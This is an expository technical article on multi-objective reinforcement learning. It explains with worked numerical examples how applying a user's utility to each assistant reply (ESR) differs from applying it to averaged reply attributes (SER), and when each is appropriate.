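# Whether a user's utility applies to each reply of an assistant or to the average over many replies

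## Replies, attributes and the two ways of applying utility

A personal assistant built on a language model answers the same person thousands of times, and its replies vary in properties such as detail, warmth and caution. Measuring how well the assistant serves that person requires a rule for turning all those replies into one number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once, offers two such rules. A designer can score each reply and average the scores, or average the replies' properties and score the average. The two rules always agree for some users but rank the same assistants differently for others, in which case the designer has to choose between them.

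A user who asks an assistant about tax forms, recipes and spreadsheet formulas might like a moderate amount of detail, say level 5 on a scale from 0 (a one-word reply) to 10 (a reply that covers every exception). One assistant writes every reply at level 5. Another alternates between terse replies at level 1 and exhaustive ones at level 9. Over a year, both average 5. The two assistants are equally good for the user if utility applies to the average, but the first is better if utility applies to each reply, because the second never writes a reply at level 5.

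By October 2026, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of those who set it up used it daily, as Сизов reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). A user who sent ten prompts a day would receive 3,650 replies in a year.

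### Basic terms

A *reply* is the assistant's complete answer to one prompt. A user's *history* is the whole sequence of that user's prompts and the assistant's replies. A *policy* is the rule by which the assistant picks its replies. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a mapping that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. For an assistant, the action is the reply, and the situation is the prompt together with any earlier conversation the assistant can draw on.

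An *attribute level* is a number for how much of some property a reply has. A reply with detail 5, warmth 7 and caution 3 has the attribute levels (5, 7, 3). These numbers can come from *reward models*, one for each attribute. A reward model is a separately trained model that scores a reply to a prompt. The *spread* of an assistant's replies is how much their attribute levels vary around the mean. The steady assistant has no spread in detail, and the alternating assistant has a lot.

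An assistant can reach an average of 5 by mixing or blending. *Mixing* means choosing between policies, at random or in turn, so that each reply comes wholly from one of them. The alternating assistant mixes a terse policy with an exhaustive one. *Blending* means making each reply's attribute levels fall between those of the two policies, as the steady assistant does.

A *utility function*, written u, turns a set of attribute levels into one number that says how good they are for the user. Much of the literature calls it a scalarisation function, because it reduces a list of numbers to a single number, a scalar. For the user who wants moderate detail, a simple choice is

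u(detail) = −|5 − detail|,

which is minus the distance between the reply's level and the favourite level. A perfect reply scores 0, and every other reply scores below that. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a function of this shape for a different purpose, to keep an agent from gathering more of a resource than it needs: utility falls again once the agent has passed a satisfactory amount.

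The simplest utility function for several attributes uses *linear weights*, which are numbers for how important each attribute is. The designer multiplies each attribute level by its weight and adds the results. Hayes and colleagues require the weights to be positive and to sum to 1. With weights of 0.5 for detail, 0.3 for warmth and 0.2 for caution, the reply (5, 7, 3) scores 2.5 + 2.1 + 0.6 = 5.2.

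### The two formulas

Let r stand for the attribute levels of one reply, and let E stand for the expected value, which over a long run of replies is the ordinary average. The *per-reply criterion* is

E[u(r)].

In words: apply the utility function to the attribute levels of each reply, then average the scores. The *average-level criterion* is

u(E[r]).

In words: average the detail, the warmth and the caution over all the replies, then apply the utility function once, to those averages.

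The two formulas contain the same symbols in a different order, and this difference is enough to separate the two assistants. Every reply of the steady assistant has detail 5 and utility 0, so it scores 0 on both criteria. Every reply of the alternating assistant is 4 points above or below the favourite level, which gives it a per-reply score of −4. But its average detail is 5, which has utility 0, so it ties with the steady assistant on the average-level criterion even though it never writes a reply at level 5. The average-level criterion depends only on the mean level of detail, so any two assistants with equal means tie on it, however much their replies vary.

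In multi-objective reinforcement learning, E[u(r)] is an instance of *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), and u(E[r]) is an instance of *scalarised expected returns* (SER). A return is the total of the rewards that a system collects over one run of a task, often with later rewards counting for less. Both names put the outer operation first, so ESR is the expected value of a scalarised return, and SER is the scalarised value of an expected return. The literature adds up rewards, but for an assistant it is more natural to average attribute levels. If the number of replies is fixed, this changes only the scale, and the utility function can be adjusted to match.

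### Where the distinction comes from

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) introduced the split between the two criteria to the field in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. They took SER as their definition throughout, as earlier work had, and raised ESR only at the end of their list of future work. They knew of no study in their field that used ESR. Hayes and colleagues later included the choice between the criteria in their step-by-step guide for practitioners and helped make the two names standard. Later papers cite both works by the dates of their journal versions, 2013 and 2022.

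To show that the order matters, Roijers and colleagues built a small decision problem with two kinds of reward. One action is a gamble that gives (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chances. The other action always gives (1, 1). The utility function multiplies the two rewards together. Leaving aside a discount factor that affects both actions alike, the gamble has an average reward of (1.5, 1.5), so its utility under SER is 2.25, against 1 for the safe action. Under ESR the gamble scores 0, because each outcome contains a zero, and the safe action still scores 1. In this problem, alternating between extremes is better under SER than always getting (1, 1), because the gamble brings in more reward in total, 3 units against 2.

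The standard case for ESR is a patient. Roijers and colleagues discuss a system that helps doctors prescribe drugs, where stronger relief of symptoms comes with worse side effects. A policy might give one patient full relief and severe side effects, and the next patient few side effects and hardly any relief. Each patient has the illness once and undergoes one treatment, however good the averages over patients may look. A patient should therefore want the highest expected utility of an individual outcome, which is what ESR measures. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates SER with a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs a day on its own servers. The company cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay, and no single video matters much.

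An assistant with one long-term user falls between these cases. The alternating assistant treats its replies much as the bad policy treats its patients, except that all the replies go to the same person, for whom they might in principle average out. Roijers and colleagues recommend SER when a policy runs many times and the return accumulates across runs, for example because the same person uses it each time. They recommend ESR when the policy runs only a few times, or when the return does not accumulate because each run serves a different person. A personal assistant serves the same user each time, but it is much less clear whether the return accumulates across its replies.

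A second example from Hayes and colleagues shows that repetition alone does not determine whether SER or ESR applies. A commuter travels to work every day. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones, and the commuter can plan for a good average, as SER does. If the employer fines every late arrival, arriving early on Tuesday does not make up for arriving late on Monday, and the commuter needs ESR. The commuter makes the same trips in both cases, so the choice depends on whether a good day can compensate for a bad one.

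For a user who wants moderate detail, the right way to apply utility depends on whether an exhaustive reply on Tuesday makes up for a terse one on Monday. It does not if Monday's reply left out the deadline for a tax form, but it may well if the user is reading up on a hobby and learns from the replies as a whole.

### Why linear weights make the question disappear

When the utility function is a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same number. With weights w₁ and w₂ for two attributes,

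E[u(r)] = E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂] = w₁E[r₁] + w₂E[r₂],

u(E[r]) = w₁E[r₁] + w₂E[r₂].

The first line follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a constant weight can move outside an average. It holds however the replies vary and for any number of attributes. With the weights from above, and with warmth at 7 and caution at 3 in every reply, the alternating assistant's terse replies score 3.2 and its exhaustive ones 7.2. Their average is 5.2, which is also the score of every reply from the steady assistant.

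Whether utility applies to each reply or to the average matters only when the utility function is nonlinear, and the function's curvature determines which assistant the choice favors. Many users have nonlinear preferences. For example, a user may prefer detail level 5 to both 1 and 9. A weighted sum cannot describe this preference, because a positive weight on detail always favors more detail and a negative weight always favors less.

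Suppose a reward model's score for detail measures how well the amount of detail suits this user, instead of how much detail there is. A reply at level 5 then gets 0, and replies at levels 1 and 9 both get −4. If a designer averages these scores and applies linear weights, the two formulas necessarily agree, and both put the alternating assistant 4 points behind (times the weight on detail). The underlying disagreement remains, but the nonlinear step now happens inside the reward model, which applies it to each reply separately. The designer has therefore adopted the per-reply criterion, perhaps without noticing. Mertens and colleagues describe the general form of this method, which is to compute the nonlinear utility at each step, add it to the measured features, and give it a weight of 1.

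Rewards in the source literature are nearly always merits, so the distinction between an amount and a merit is easy to miss there. Roijers and colleagues assume that more of any reward, other things being equal, is never worse, and they suspect that an exception would need "a highly unnatural notion of reward". Detail, warmth and caution are amounts, and a user can easily have too much of each. For such a user, the two criteria differ only if the attribute levels record amounts, as they do below.

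### What counts as an episode

In its original setting, the utility function applies to an *episode*, one complete run of a task, such as a course of treatment or a trip to work. An assistant's work does not divide into episodes as obviously. An episode could be a single reply, a session of many replies, or years of use, and the literature on the two criteria does not settle which.

The meaning of ESR depends on what counts as an episode. If an episode is a reply, ESR is the per-reply criterion. If it is a session, ESR is the *session criterion*, which applies the utility function to each session's average levels and then averages the results over sessions. If it is a user's entire history, the averaging over replies happens inside the utility function, so for that one user ESR is the same as the average-level criterion.

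Mertens and colleagues use the name *returns of scalarised rewards* (RSR) for a case that the older pair leaves out. In RSR, the utility function applies to each step within an episode, and the step scores are then added up. If a session is the episode and a reply is a step, scoring each reply separately is RSR and not ESR. They also argue that one problem can call for several of these criteria at once, because some effects on the user are immediate and others build up slowly.

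*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula, G(E[F(R)]), that can apply utility at both levels at once. R is the return of one episode, F transforms it before the averaging, and G combines the averages afterwards. If F leaves the returns unchanged, the formula is SER, and if G only adds up the averages, it is ESR. If both functions are nonlinear, a designer could use F to penalise each badly judged reply and G to keep the assistant's long-run averages in balance.

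## When the two criteria recommend different assistants

When utility is nonlinear, variation between replies matters in two ways. Variation around a fixed mean can change the per-reply score but not the average-level score, as with the steady and alternating assistants. Variation also lets an assistant reach averages that none of its individual replies has, which counts only under the average-level criterion. Below, a per-reply user is someone whose satisfaction follows the per-reply criterion, and an average-level user is someone whose satisfaction follows the average-level criterion.

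### Spread around a fixed mean

A standard result called Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the gap between the two scores. Take a utility function that is concave, which means that its graph bends downward, so that each further unit of detail adds less than the one before or takes away more. Let m be the mean level of detail, and draw the tangent line to the graph at m. A concave graph never rises above its tangent, so every reply satisfies

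u(r) ≤ u(m) + u′(m)(r − m),

where u′(m) is the slope at the mean. Now average both sides over all replies. The deviations r − m average to zero, so the last term vanishes:

E[u(r)] ≤ u(m) = u(E[r]).

The left side is the per-reply score and the right side is the average-level score. The inequality is reversed for a convex function, whose graph bends upward.

To estimate the size of the gap, replace the tangent line with a parabola that also matches the curvature at the mean:

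u(r) ≈ u(m) + u′(m)(r − m) + ½u″(m)(r − m)².

Averaging again removes the middle term and leaves

E[u(r)] − u(E[r]) ≈ ½u″(m) · Var(r).

The variance Var(r) is the average squared distance from the mean, and u″(m) is the second derivative, which is negative if u is concave and positive if u is convex. The gap therefore grows with the curvature and the square of the spread.

For example, suppose a user's utility is the natural logarithm of detail. If an assistant alternates between levels 4 and 6, the variance is 1 and u″(5) is −1/25, so the formula gives a gap of −0.02, which matches the exact gap to two decimal places. With levels 1 and 9, the variance is 16 and the formula gives −0.32, but the exact gap is −0.51. The approximation is good only when replies stay near the mean.

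It is exact for a user whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from level 5, that is, u = −(detail − 5)². In that case

E[u(r)] = −(m − 5)² − Var(r).

The average-level score is the first term alone. Suppose one assistant always writes at level 6 and another alternates between 3 and 7. The steady assistant is always slightly too detailed and scores −1 on both criteria. The alternating one has a mean of 5, so it scores 0 on the average-level criterion, but each of its replies is 2 points off, so its per-reply score is −4. The per-reply user should therefore choose the steady assistant, and the average-level user should choose the alternating one.

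The function −|5 − detail| has no second derivative at its peak, so the approximation fails there, although Jensen's inequality still holds. On each side of the peak the graph is a straight line, so an assistant that alternates between levels 6 and 8 has the same per-reply score, −2, as one that always writes at level 7. Spread lowers this user's per-reply score only when the replies fall on both sides of the favourite level.

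With several attributes, the gap between the two scores also depends on whether the attributes rise and fall together. If utility is detail times warmth, the ESR score minus the SER score equals the covariance of the two attributes, which is positive if more detailed replies tend to be warmer and negative if they tend to be colder. The gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 3) has a covariance of −2.25, so its SER score is 2.25 but its ESR score is 0. A gamble between (3, 3) and (0, 0) has the same average and spread in each attribute, but its covariance is +2.25, so its ESR score is 4.5.

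The gap also distorts estimates of the average-level score from a sample. Suppose a tester draws n replies, averages their levels and applies u to the result. The sample average has variance Var(r)/n, so a concave u makes the tester's figure too low on average. If an assistant picks level 1 or level 9 at random and the user has the squared penalty, the true average-level score is 0, but the expected figure is −1.6 from ten replies and −0.16 from a hundred. Kim and colleagues rearrange their training objective to avoid this bias. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the heavy data requirements of earlier training methods for nonlinear utility to the same cause. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best policy, and those earlier methods needed many more. The paper's own method also needs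 only on the order of 1/ε².

### Four shapes of utility

| Shape of the utility function | Example of a user | Effect of more spread on the per-reply score | Effect on the average-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | Each extra unit of detail helps less than the last | Lowers it | None |
| Convex | Each extra unit of detail helps more than the last | Raises it | None |
| Linear | Every unit of detail is worth the same | None | None |
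| Threshold at 5 | A reply is useful only if its detail reaches 5 | Lowers it if the mean is above 5, raises it if the mean is below 5 | None |

A threshold function is neither concave nor convex, because it is flat on both sides of a jump. Let u be 1 for a reply with detail 5 or more and 0 for any other reply. The per-reply score is then the share of replies that reach the threshold. Suppose that detail follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2. (A bell curve runs slightly past the ends of a scale from 0 to 10, which makes little difference here.)

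When the mean is 6, the threshold of 5 lies half a standard deviation below it. About 69% of replies reach the threshold, so the per-reply score is 0.69. The average-level score is 1 because the mean is above the threshold. When the mean is 4, only 31% of replies reach the threshold, so the per-reply score is 0.31 and the average-level score is 0.

If the standard deviation doubles to 4, the per-reply scores become 0.60 and 0.40. A wider spread puts more replies below the threshold when the mean is above it, and more replies above the threshold when the mean is below it. The two users also value small improvements very differently. When the mean rises from 4.9 to 5.1 and the standard deviation stays at 2, the average-level score jumps from 0 to 1, while the per-reply score rises only from 0.48 to 0.52.

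### Averages that only a mixture can reach

So far the mean has been fixed, but an assistant that varies its replies can also reach means that a steady one cannot. Let policy A have average levels a, and let policy B have average levels b. An assistant that uses A for a share p of its replies and B for the rest has the averages

p·a + (1 − p)·b,

which is a point on the straight line from b to a. Any share between 0 and 1 is possible, so every point between two attainable averages is attainable as well. A set with this property is convex.

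*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if there are finitely many possible situations and actions, the attainable averages form a convex polytope (a convex polygon generalized to any number of dimensions). The proof requires stochastic policies, which may choose among several replies at random. A deterministic policy always gives the same reply in the same situation. According to Mertens and colleagues, deterministic policies supply the corners of the shape, and stochastic ones fill the gaps between them.

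Convexity matters for linear weights, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as by far the most popular way of combining several objectives. Suppose the user wants more of every attribute, at least over the range the assistant can reach. An average is efficient (or "Pareto optimal") if no other attainable average has more of one attribute without having less of another. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line across the polygon until it touches the last attainable point. Because the polygon is convex, every efficient point is the last one touched by some line. Qiu and colleagues prove that positive linear weights can therefore find every efficient stochastic policy. They also show that the same weights can miss some efficient deterministic policies, because the averages of deterministic policies alone are scattered points.

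A tie can still prevent the designer from using the weights to choose a particular efficient point. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions, one with rewards (0.2, 0.8) and the other with rewards (0.8, 0.2). All mixtures lie on the line between these points. Unequal weights always select one of the two ends, while equal weights make every point on the line tie, so a designer who wants (0.5, 0.5) cannot single it out. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation instead. It multiplies each average's shortfall from the best attainable level by a weight, and makes the largest result as small as possible. Equal weights then select (0.5, 0.5), and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 select (0.6, 0.4), if one ignores a tiny constant in their formula.

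None of this helps a per-reply user. Write U_A and U_B for the per-reply scores of the two policies. The mixture's score is

E[u(r)] = p·U_A + (1 − p)·U_B,

and an average of two numbers is never larger than the larger of them. Whatever the shape of the utility function, one of the two policies on its own is at least as good for this user as any mixture of them.

### Three ways to reply

Kim and colleagues show the disagreement in a small problem with three actions, whose outcomes follow from formulas in their appendix and are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The utility function is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two numbers, which equals the logarithm of their product. For an assistant, the numbers could be a reply's detail and warmth. The first style of reply would then be thorough but cold, the second moderate in both, and the third warm but thin.

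| Policy | Average levels | Average-level score | Per-reply score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | (9, 1) | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| Even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9) | (5, 5) | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |

The average-level user should choose the even mix. No policy does better, because the two averages cannot add up to more than 10, and for a given sum the product is largest when the two numbers are equal. The per-reply user should choose (4, 4) every time. For that user, the even mix is no better than always being thorough and cold.

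No linear weights make (4, 4) the best action. If detail has weight w and warmth has weight 1 − w, the three actions score 8w + 1, 4 and 9 − 8w. For the middle action to win, w would have to be both at most 0.375 and at least 0.625. At equal weights, the two extremes tie at 5 and the middle action scores 4. As before, the tie is a problem because any mix of the extremes maximises the weighted sum, but a mix with one quarter thorough replies averages (3, 7) and has an average-level score of log 21, below the even mix's log 25.

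Linear weights can still lead to the right mixture, because an average-level user responds to small changes in the averages like someone with linear weights. The weights on detail and warmth are the slopes of the utility function at the current averages. At (5, 5) both slopes are 1/5, so detail and warmth count equally, and both extreme replies are worth more than the moderate one. If the averages were (9, 1), warmth would count nine times as much as detail. The value of one more warm reply to the average-level user thus depends on all the other replies. A designer needs to know the overall averages to rate a single reply for this user, but not for the per-reply user.

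How far does the disagreement depend on the particular numbers? Replace the moderate reply (4, 4) with (c, c). The average-level user prefers the even mix of extremes as long as c is below 5. The per-reply user prefers the moderate reply as soon as c² exceeds 9, that is, when c is above 3. The two users disagree if c lies between 3 and 5. Above 5, both want the moderate reply, and equal weights select it. The conflict therefore arises when blending is possible but costly, so that a reply with some of each attribute has less of both than the midpoint of two specialised replies. (Averaging the parameters of two models is a different operation from mixing them, since it produces one new model.)

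The same pattern appears in policies that Kim and colleagues trained. In one test, a taxi serves two groups of passengers. The policy trained for ESR served both groups in every episode. For example, after three deliveries for the first group, it switched to the second. The policy trained for SER served only one group per episode, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, so it achieved balance only across episodes. In another test, an agent moves through a maze with three goal regions. The SER policy had higher average returns than the ESR policy, but its returns were spread much more widely.

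A designer who does not yet know the user's utility function has to keep more policies for a per-reply user. If an average-level user wants more of everything, the designer can discard (4, 4), because the mixture with averages (5, 5) beats it on both attributes, but the designer has to keep (4, 4) for a per-reply user. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines a set of candidate policies that accounts for whole distributions of returns. This set contains every policy with efficient averages and others that are optimal only under ESR. The paper also looks for ways to prune the set, starting from an older result about distributions of a single quantity. If a mixture of several distributions is at least as likely as another distribution to exceed any given level, then each user prefers at least one member of the mixture to that other distribution. Different users may prefer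 different members, but none needs the mixture itself.

### Fish and wood

A problem in which the two goods are useless without each other makes the contrast sharper. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, describe a cook who has until 5 p.m. to gather fish at a river and firewood in the woods. An attempt to catch a fish succeeds with probability 0.1, and an attempt to gather wood succeeds with probability 0.9. Walking from one place to the other takes one time step. Grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the number of fish that the cook can grill:

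u = min(fish, ⌊wood/2⌋),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the cook tosses a coin each day to decide whether to gather only fish or only wood. The average haul contains both, so the policy does well under SER. Under ESR it scores 0, because the cook never has both fish and a fire on the same evening.

To see the size of the difference, suppose the cook has 100 time steps and the walk to the woods takes no time. A day of fishing brings 10 fish on average, and a day in the woods brings 90 pieces of wood. The coin toss gives averages of 5 fish and 45 pieces of wood, for a utility of 5. Fishing on 82% of days gives averages of 8.2 fish and 16.2 pieces of wood, which raises the utility to 8, but the cook still grills no fish on any day.

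The per-reply counterpart is a cook who divides each day between the two places. About 81 steps of fishing, one step of walking and 18 steps of gathering wood bring 8.1 fish and 16.2 pieces of wood on average, so this policy also scores 8 under SER. Its ESR score is lower because the catch varies from day to day, and extra wood is useless on a day with too few fish. The cook can recover some of the loss by adjusting the plan to the catch. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé give the example of a cook who is still at the river with five steps left. A cook with two fish should leave at once and try for four pieces of wood, while one with no fish should keep fishing for another step or two. In their experiments on this problem, learners that could take account of what they had already gathered did much better than learners that could not.

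Unlike the three-action problem, this one has a policy that does well on both criteria, because dividing the day loses almost nothing. An assistant can face either kind of problem. Someone learning to program may need code and an explanation of it in the same reply. An assistant that gives only code in half its replies and only explanations in the other half has good averages but is of little use to that person. If one reply can include both without making either much worse, even the average-level user loses little when the assistant combines them.

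A designer can also want consistency without accepting the per-reply criterion (ESR). *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* (2020) studies Space Traders, a problem in which a ship tries to complete a mission quickly and without failing. A mixture that uses one policy with probability 0.65 and another with probability 0.35 succeeds about 90% of the time and takes 13.2 units of time on average, which is better on both counts than a deterministic policy. The paper considers ESR clearly inappropriate for Space Traders, but it also warns that policies that vary so widely may not suit every use, and it calls for methods that find the best deterministic policy under SER. SER itself gives no reason to consider only deterministic policies, so a designer who wants consistency under SER has to impose it as a separate rule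 and accept worse averages.

### How many policies a mixture needs

The best mixture for an average-level user can be simple. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) study averages per time step over an unlimited run, which are close to the average attribute levels of a long history. They prove that if the user always wants to improve each of K objectives, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, so an assistant with three attributes would need to mix at most three.

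The proof is geometric. The best average must lie on the boundary of the polytope, because the assistant could still improve every attribute from any interior point. Each face of the boundary has at most K − 1 dimensions. Carathéodory's theorem implies that any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most K of its corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

A user who likes a moderate level of detail doesn't meet the condition of always wanting to improve each objective. That user's best average can lie in the interior, where the same theorem allows K + 1 policies. For example, if an assistant has only a terse policy at level 1 and an exhaustive one at level 9, it must mix the two to average 5, even though detail is the only attribute.

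The policies in a mixture can also be nearly identical. Luo and Pappas show that policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one situation, so an assistant that aims for a point on the edge between them has to randomise only there. The probabilities depend on how often that situation comes up. To get averages that give weight b to the first policy and 1 − b to the second, the assistant should follow the first policy in that situation with probability

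α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in it. Suppose that two policies differ only in how they answer vague requests. Under the first, 20% of prompts are vague, because its answers lead to more vague follow-ups. Under the second, 10% are. For equal weight, the assistant should use the first policy's answer two thirds of the time. After that answer the next vague request comes after 5 prompts on average, and after the other answer it takes 10, so the shorter stretches have to occur twice as often.

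These results assume that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that no policy can leave the assistant stuck in one of several separate sets of situations depending on chance.

### When a best policy exists

Under both criteria, a designer should choose the policy with the highest score, but for some utility functions no such policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, derives conditions under which one exists. Under SER, the utility function only needs to be continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. This is because the attainable averages form a polytope that includes its boundary, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a set. The best policy can also be stationary, meaning that its choices depend only on the current situation.

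It is not enough that the user always prefers more. In Rodriguez-Soto's counterexample, one action yields (1, 0) and the other yields (0, 1). The utility is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. In terms of an assistant, the user mainly wants y but insists on at least a trace of x. If the assistant takes the first action with probability p, its averages are (p, 1 − p), and for any p above zero the average-level score is

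p/2 + (1 − p) + 1 = 2 − p/2.

Under the average-level criterion, the score rises toward 2 as p shrinks but never reaches it, and at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the score drops to 1. This criterion therefore recommends taking the first action as rarely as possible without giving it up entirely. Under the per-reply criterion, a reply of the first kind scores 1.5 for the same user and a reply of the second kind scores 1, so the assistant should always take the first action.

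When the user's utility is an increasing nonlinear function of a weighted sum, such as its square root, the average-level criterion is as simple as with linear weights. A larger weighted sum always has a larger square root, so the ranking of averages is the same with or without the root. Rodriguez-Soto proves that a deterministic optimum then always exists under this criterion and stays optimal in every later situation. This simplicity does not carry over to the per-reply criterion, where the function's shape matters. Suppose one assistant's weighted sum is 4 in every reply, while another's is 0 or 10 with equal chances. The average-level criterion favors the varied assistant, with a utility of √5 (about 2.24) against √4 (2). The per-reply criterion favors the steady one, because the varied assistant's average utility is only about 1.58.

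If each reply is a separate episode and the assistant chooses from a finite list of replies, a best policy for the per-reply user always exists. The assistant can score every reply available in the situation and pick the one with the highest score. This requires no continuity assumption and does not depend on the levels of earlier replies.

ESR is harder when an episode has several steps. Rodriguez-Soto shows that a continuous utility function again guarantees a stationary optimum, assuming that stationary policies can produce every return that any policy can. He conjectures this but does not prove it. A more serious problem for the claim that the optimum is stationary is that the best action can depend on rewards already received. Kim and colleagues point out that if the episode in their three-action problem begins with a reward of (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9). Their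 products are 11, 24 and 27, so the best action changes from the moderate one to the one that adds (1, 9).

Now suppose chance decides whether the episode begins with (2, 0) or with nothing, and utility is the product of the two totals, which is continuous. A policy that depends on the first step can take the moderate action after nothing and the (1, 9) action after (2, 0), for an average of (16 + 27)/2 = 21.5. A stationary policy must choose the same way in both cases, and its best option is always to take the moderate action, for an average of (16 + 24)/2 = 20. Stationary policies can produce every possible total in this problem, so the assumption holds but the conclusion fails. At most, the theorem can identify the best stationary policy. Rodriguez-Soto himself expects that algorithms for ESR will have to search for non-stationary policies.

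Even when a best policy exists at the start of an episode, it may stop being the best partway through. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, utility is the sum of the squares of the two totals. The first step yields (1, 0), and the second offers a choice between (0, 6) and (4, 4). Over both steps, (4, 4) is better, by 41 to 37, but if only the second step counts, (0, 6) is better, by 36 to 32. A similar example exists for SER. A user who reassesses an assistant halfway through a year, and counts only the remaining months, may therefore want a different policy from the one that was best for the whole year.

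## Single replies, sessions and lifetimes as the unit of utility

The number of replies a user judges together can change which assistant is best, even when the user's tastes and the assistants stay the same. Under the per-reply criterion, the user judges one reply at a time, and under the average-level criterion, the user judges an unlimited number together. The session criterion lies between them, and is closer to the average-level criterion when sessions contain more replies.

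### From one reply to many

Suppose a user's utility for an average detail level of a is

u(a) = 10 − (a − 5)².

One assistant writes each reply at level 2 or level 8 with equal chances, regardless of its other replies. Its mean is 5, and because every reply is 3 levels from the mean, its variance is 9. If the user judges n replies together, utility depends on their average, āₙ. This average has variance 9/n. The expected utility is therefore

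E[u(āₙ)] = 10 − E[(āₙ − 5)²] = 10 − 9/n.

| Replies judged together | Level 2 or 8 at random | Always level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 9.91 | 9 |
| No limit | 10 | 9 |

With three replies, the probability that all three have the same level is 1/4, in which case the average is 2 or 8 and the utility is 1. Otherwise the average is 4 or 6 and the utility is 9. The expected utility is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.

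The assistant that always writes at level 6 is slightly too detailed and scores 9 however many replies the user judges together, so mixing wins only when that number is more than nine. Against an assistant that always writes at level 5.5, mixing wins only beyond 36 replies. In general, if the mixing assistant has the right mean and variance V, and the steady assistant misses the favourite level by d, mixing wins when the user judges more than V/d² replies together. Roijers and colleagues recommend SER for "many" runs, and the formula gives how many mixing needs to beat a particular steady assistant.

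The session criterion depends on the length of sessions, not their number. A user with a thousand sessions of three replies each receives 3,000 replies, but the session score is still 7. Short sessions also lower the score more than long ones raise it. If half the sessions have one reply and half have 17, the mean length is nine, but the score is only about 5.2.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study the same scale in a more general setting. They define utility as a nonlinear function of the share of time a system spends in each situation, measured over n complete runs, or *trials*. A designer who optimises for infinitely many trials may choose the wrong policy for n trials. If the utility function has a limited slope, the resulting loss is, with high probability, below a bound proportional to 1/√n.

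Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower bound on the gap between the scores for K trials and for infinitely many. If the curvature of the function is at least c everywhere, the gap is at least c/(2K) times the sum of the shares' variances in a single trial. The squared penalty has a curvature of 2, so with replies as trials this bound is 9/n, which is the exact gap.

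The gap can shrink more slowly when the utility function has a kink. If the user's utility is 10 − |a − 5|, random mixing loses 3 points when the user judges one reply and about 0.24 when the user judges a hundred together. With the squared penalty, the loss falls from 9 to 0.09. Under the kinked function, mixing still does better than a constant level of 6 once the user judges six or more replies together, because a single large miss loses fewer points than under the squared penalty.

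### When replies depend on each other

The formula 10 − 9/n assumes that the assistant chooses the level of each reply independently. If it instead picks one style for the whole session, either terse or exhaustive, the session average is 2 or 8, and the session scores 1 regardless of its length.

An assistant that remembers its last reply and alternates does much better. In a session with an even number of replies, the average is exactly 5 and the score is 10. With an odd number, one unpaired reply moves the average by 3/n, so the score is 10 − 9/n². The alternating assistant therefore ties with a constant level 6 in a session of three replies and beats it in sessions of two replies or more than three. The independent, once-per-session and alternating assistants have the same mean and the same spread, so a designer cannot work out the session score from those two figures alone.

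Partial dependence between replies can matter a lot. If the assistant keeps the style of its previous reply 90% of the time, mixing needs at least 77 replies, rather than ten, to beat a constant level 6. If the assistant instead writes 70% of its replies at level 8 in half of its sessions and 30% in the other half, long sessions average close to 6.2 or 3.8. Their score approaches 8.56, and this kind of mixing does not beat a constant level 6 at any session length.

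Santos, Sardinha and Melo describe when the gap between one trial and infinitely many remains even if the trial never ends. In their main example, it remains because the first choice puts the system in one of two situations for good. The gap disappears if the system always ends up in the same set of situations and keeps moving through all of them, because the long-run averages of one trial then settle at their expected values. It also disappeared from all their examples when they added a little noise, so that the system could always escape. Similarly, an assistant will satisfy an average-level user in the end if it changes style even rarely, but not if it never does.

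This result assumes that all steps count equally. If steps count for less the further away they are in time (discounting), a gap can remain even in an endless trial. If a user's overall impression gives each reply 0.8 times the weight of the next one, random mixing between levels 2 and 8 scores 9, the same as if the user had judged nine replies with equal weight. For a weight ratio of γ, the equivalent number of replies is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199 for γ = 0.99. Years of use do not raise this number, so they do not bring the user any closer to the average-level criterion.

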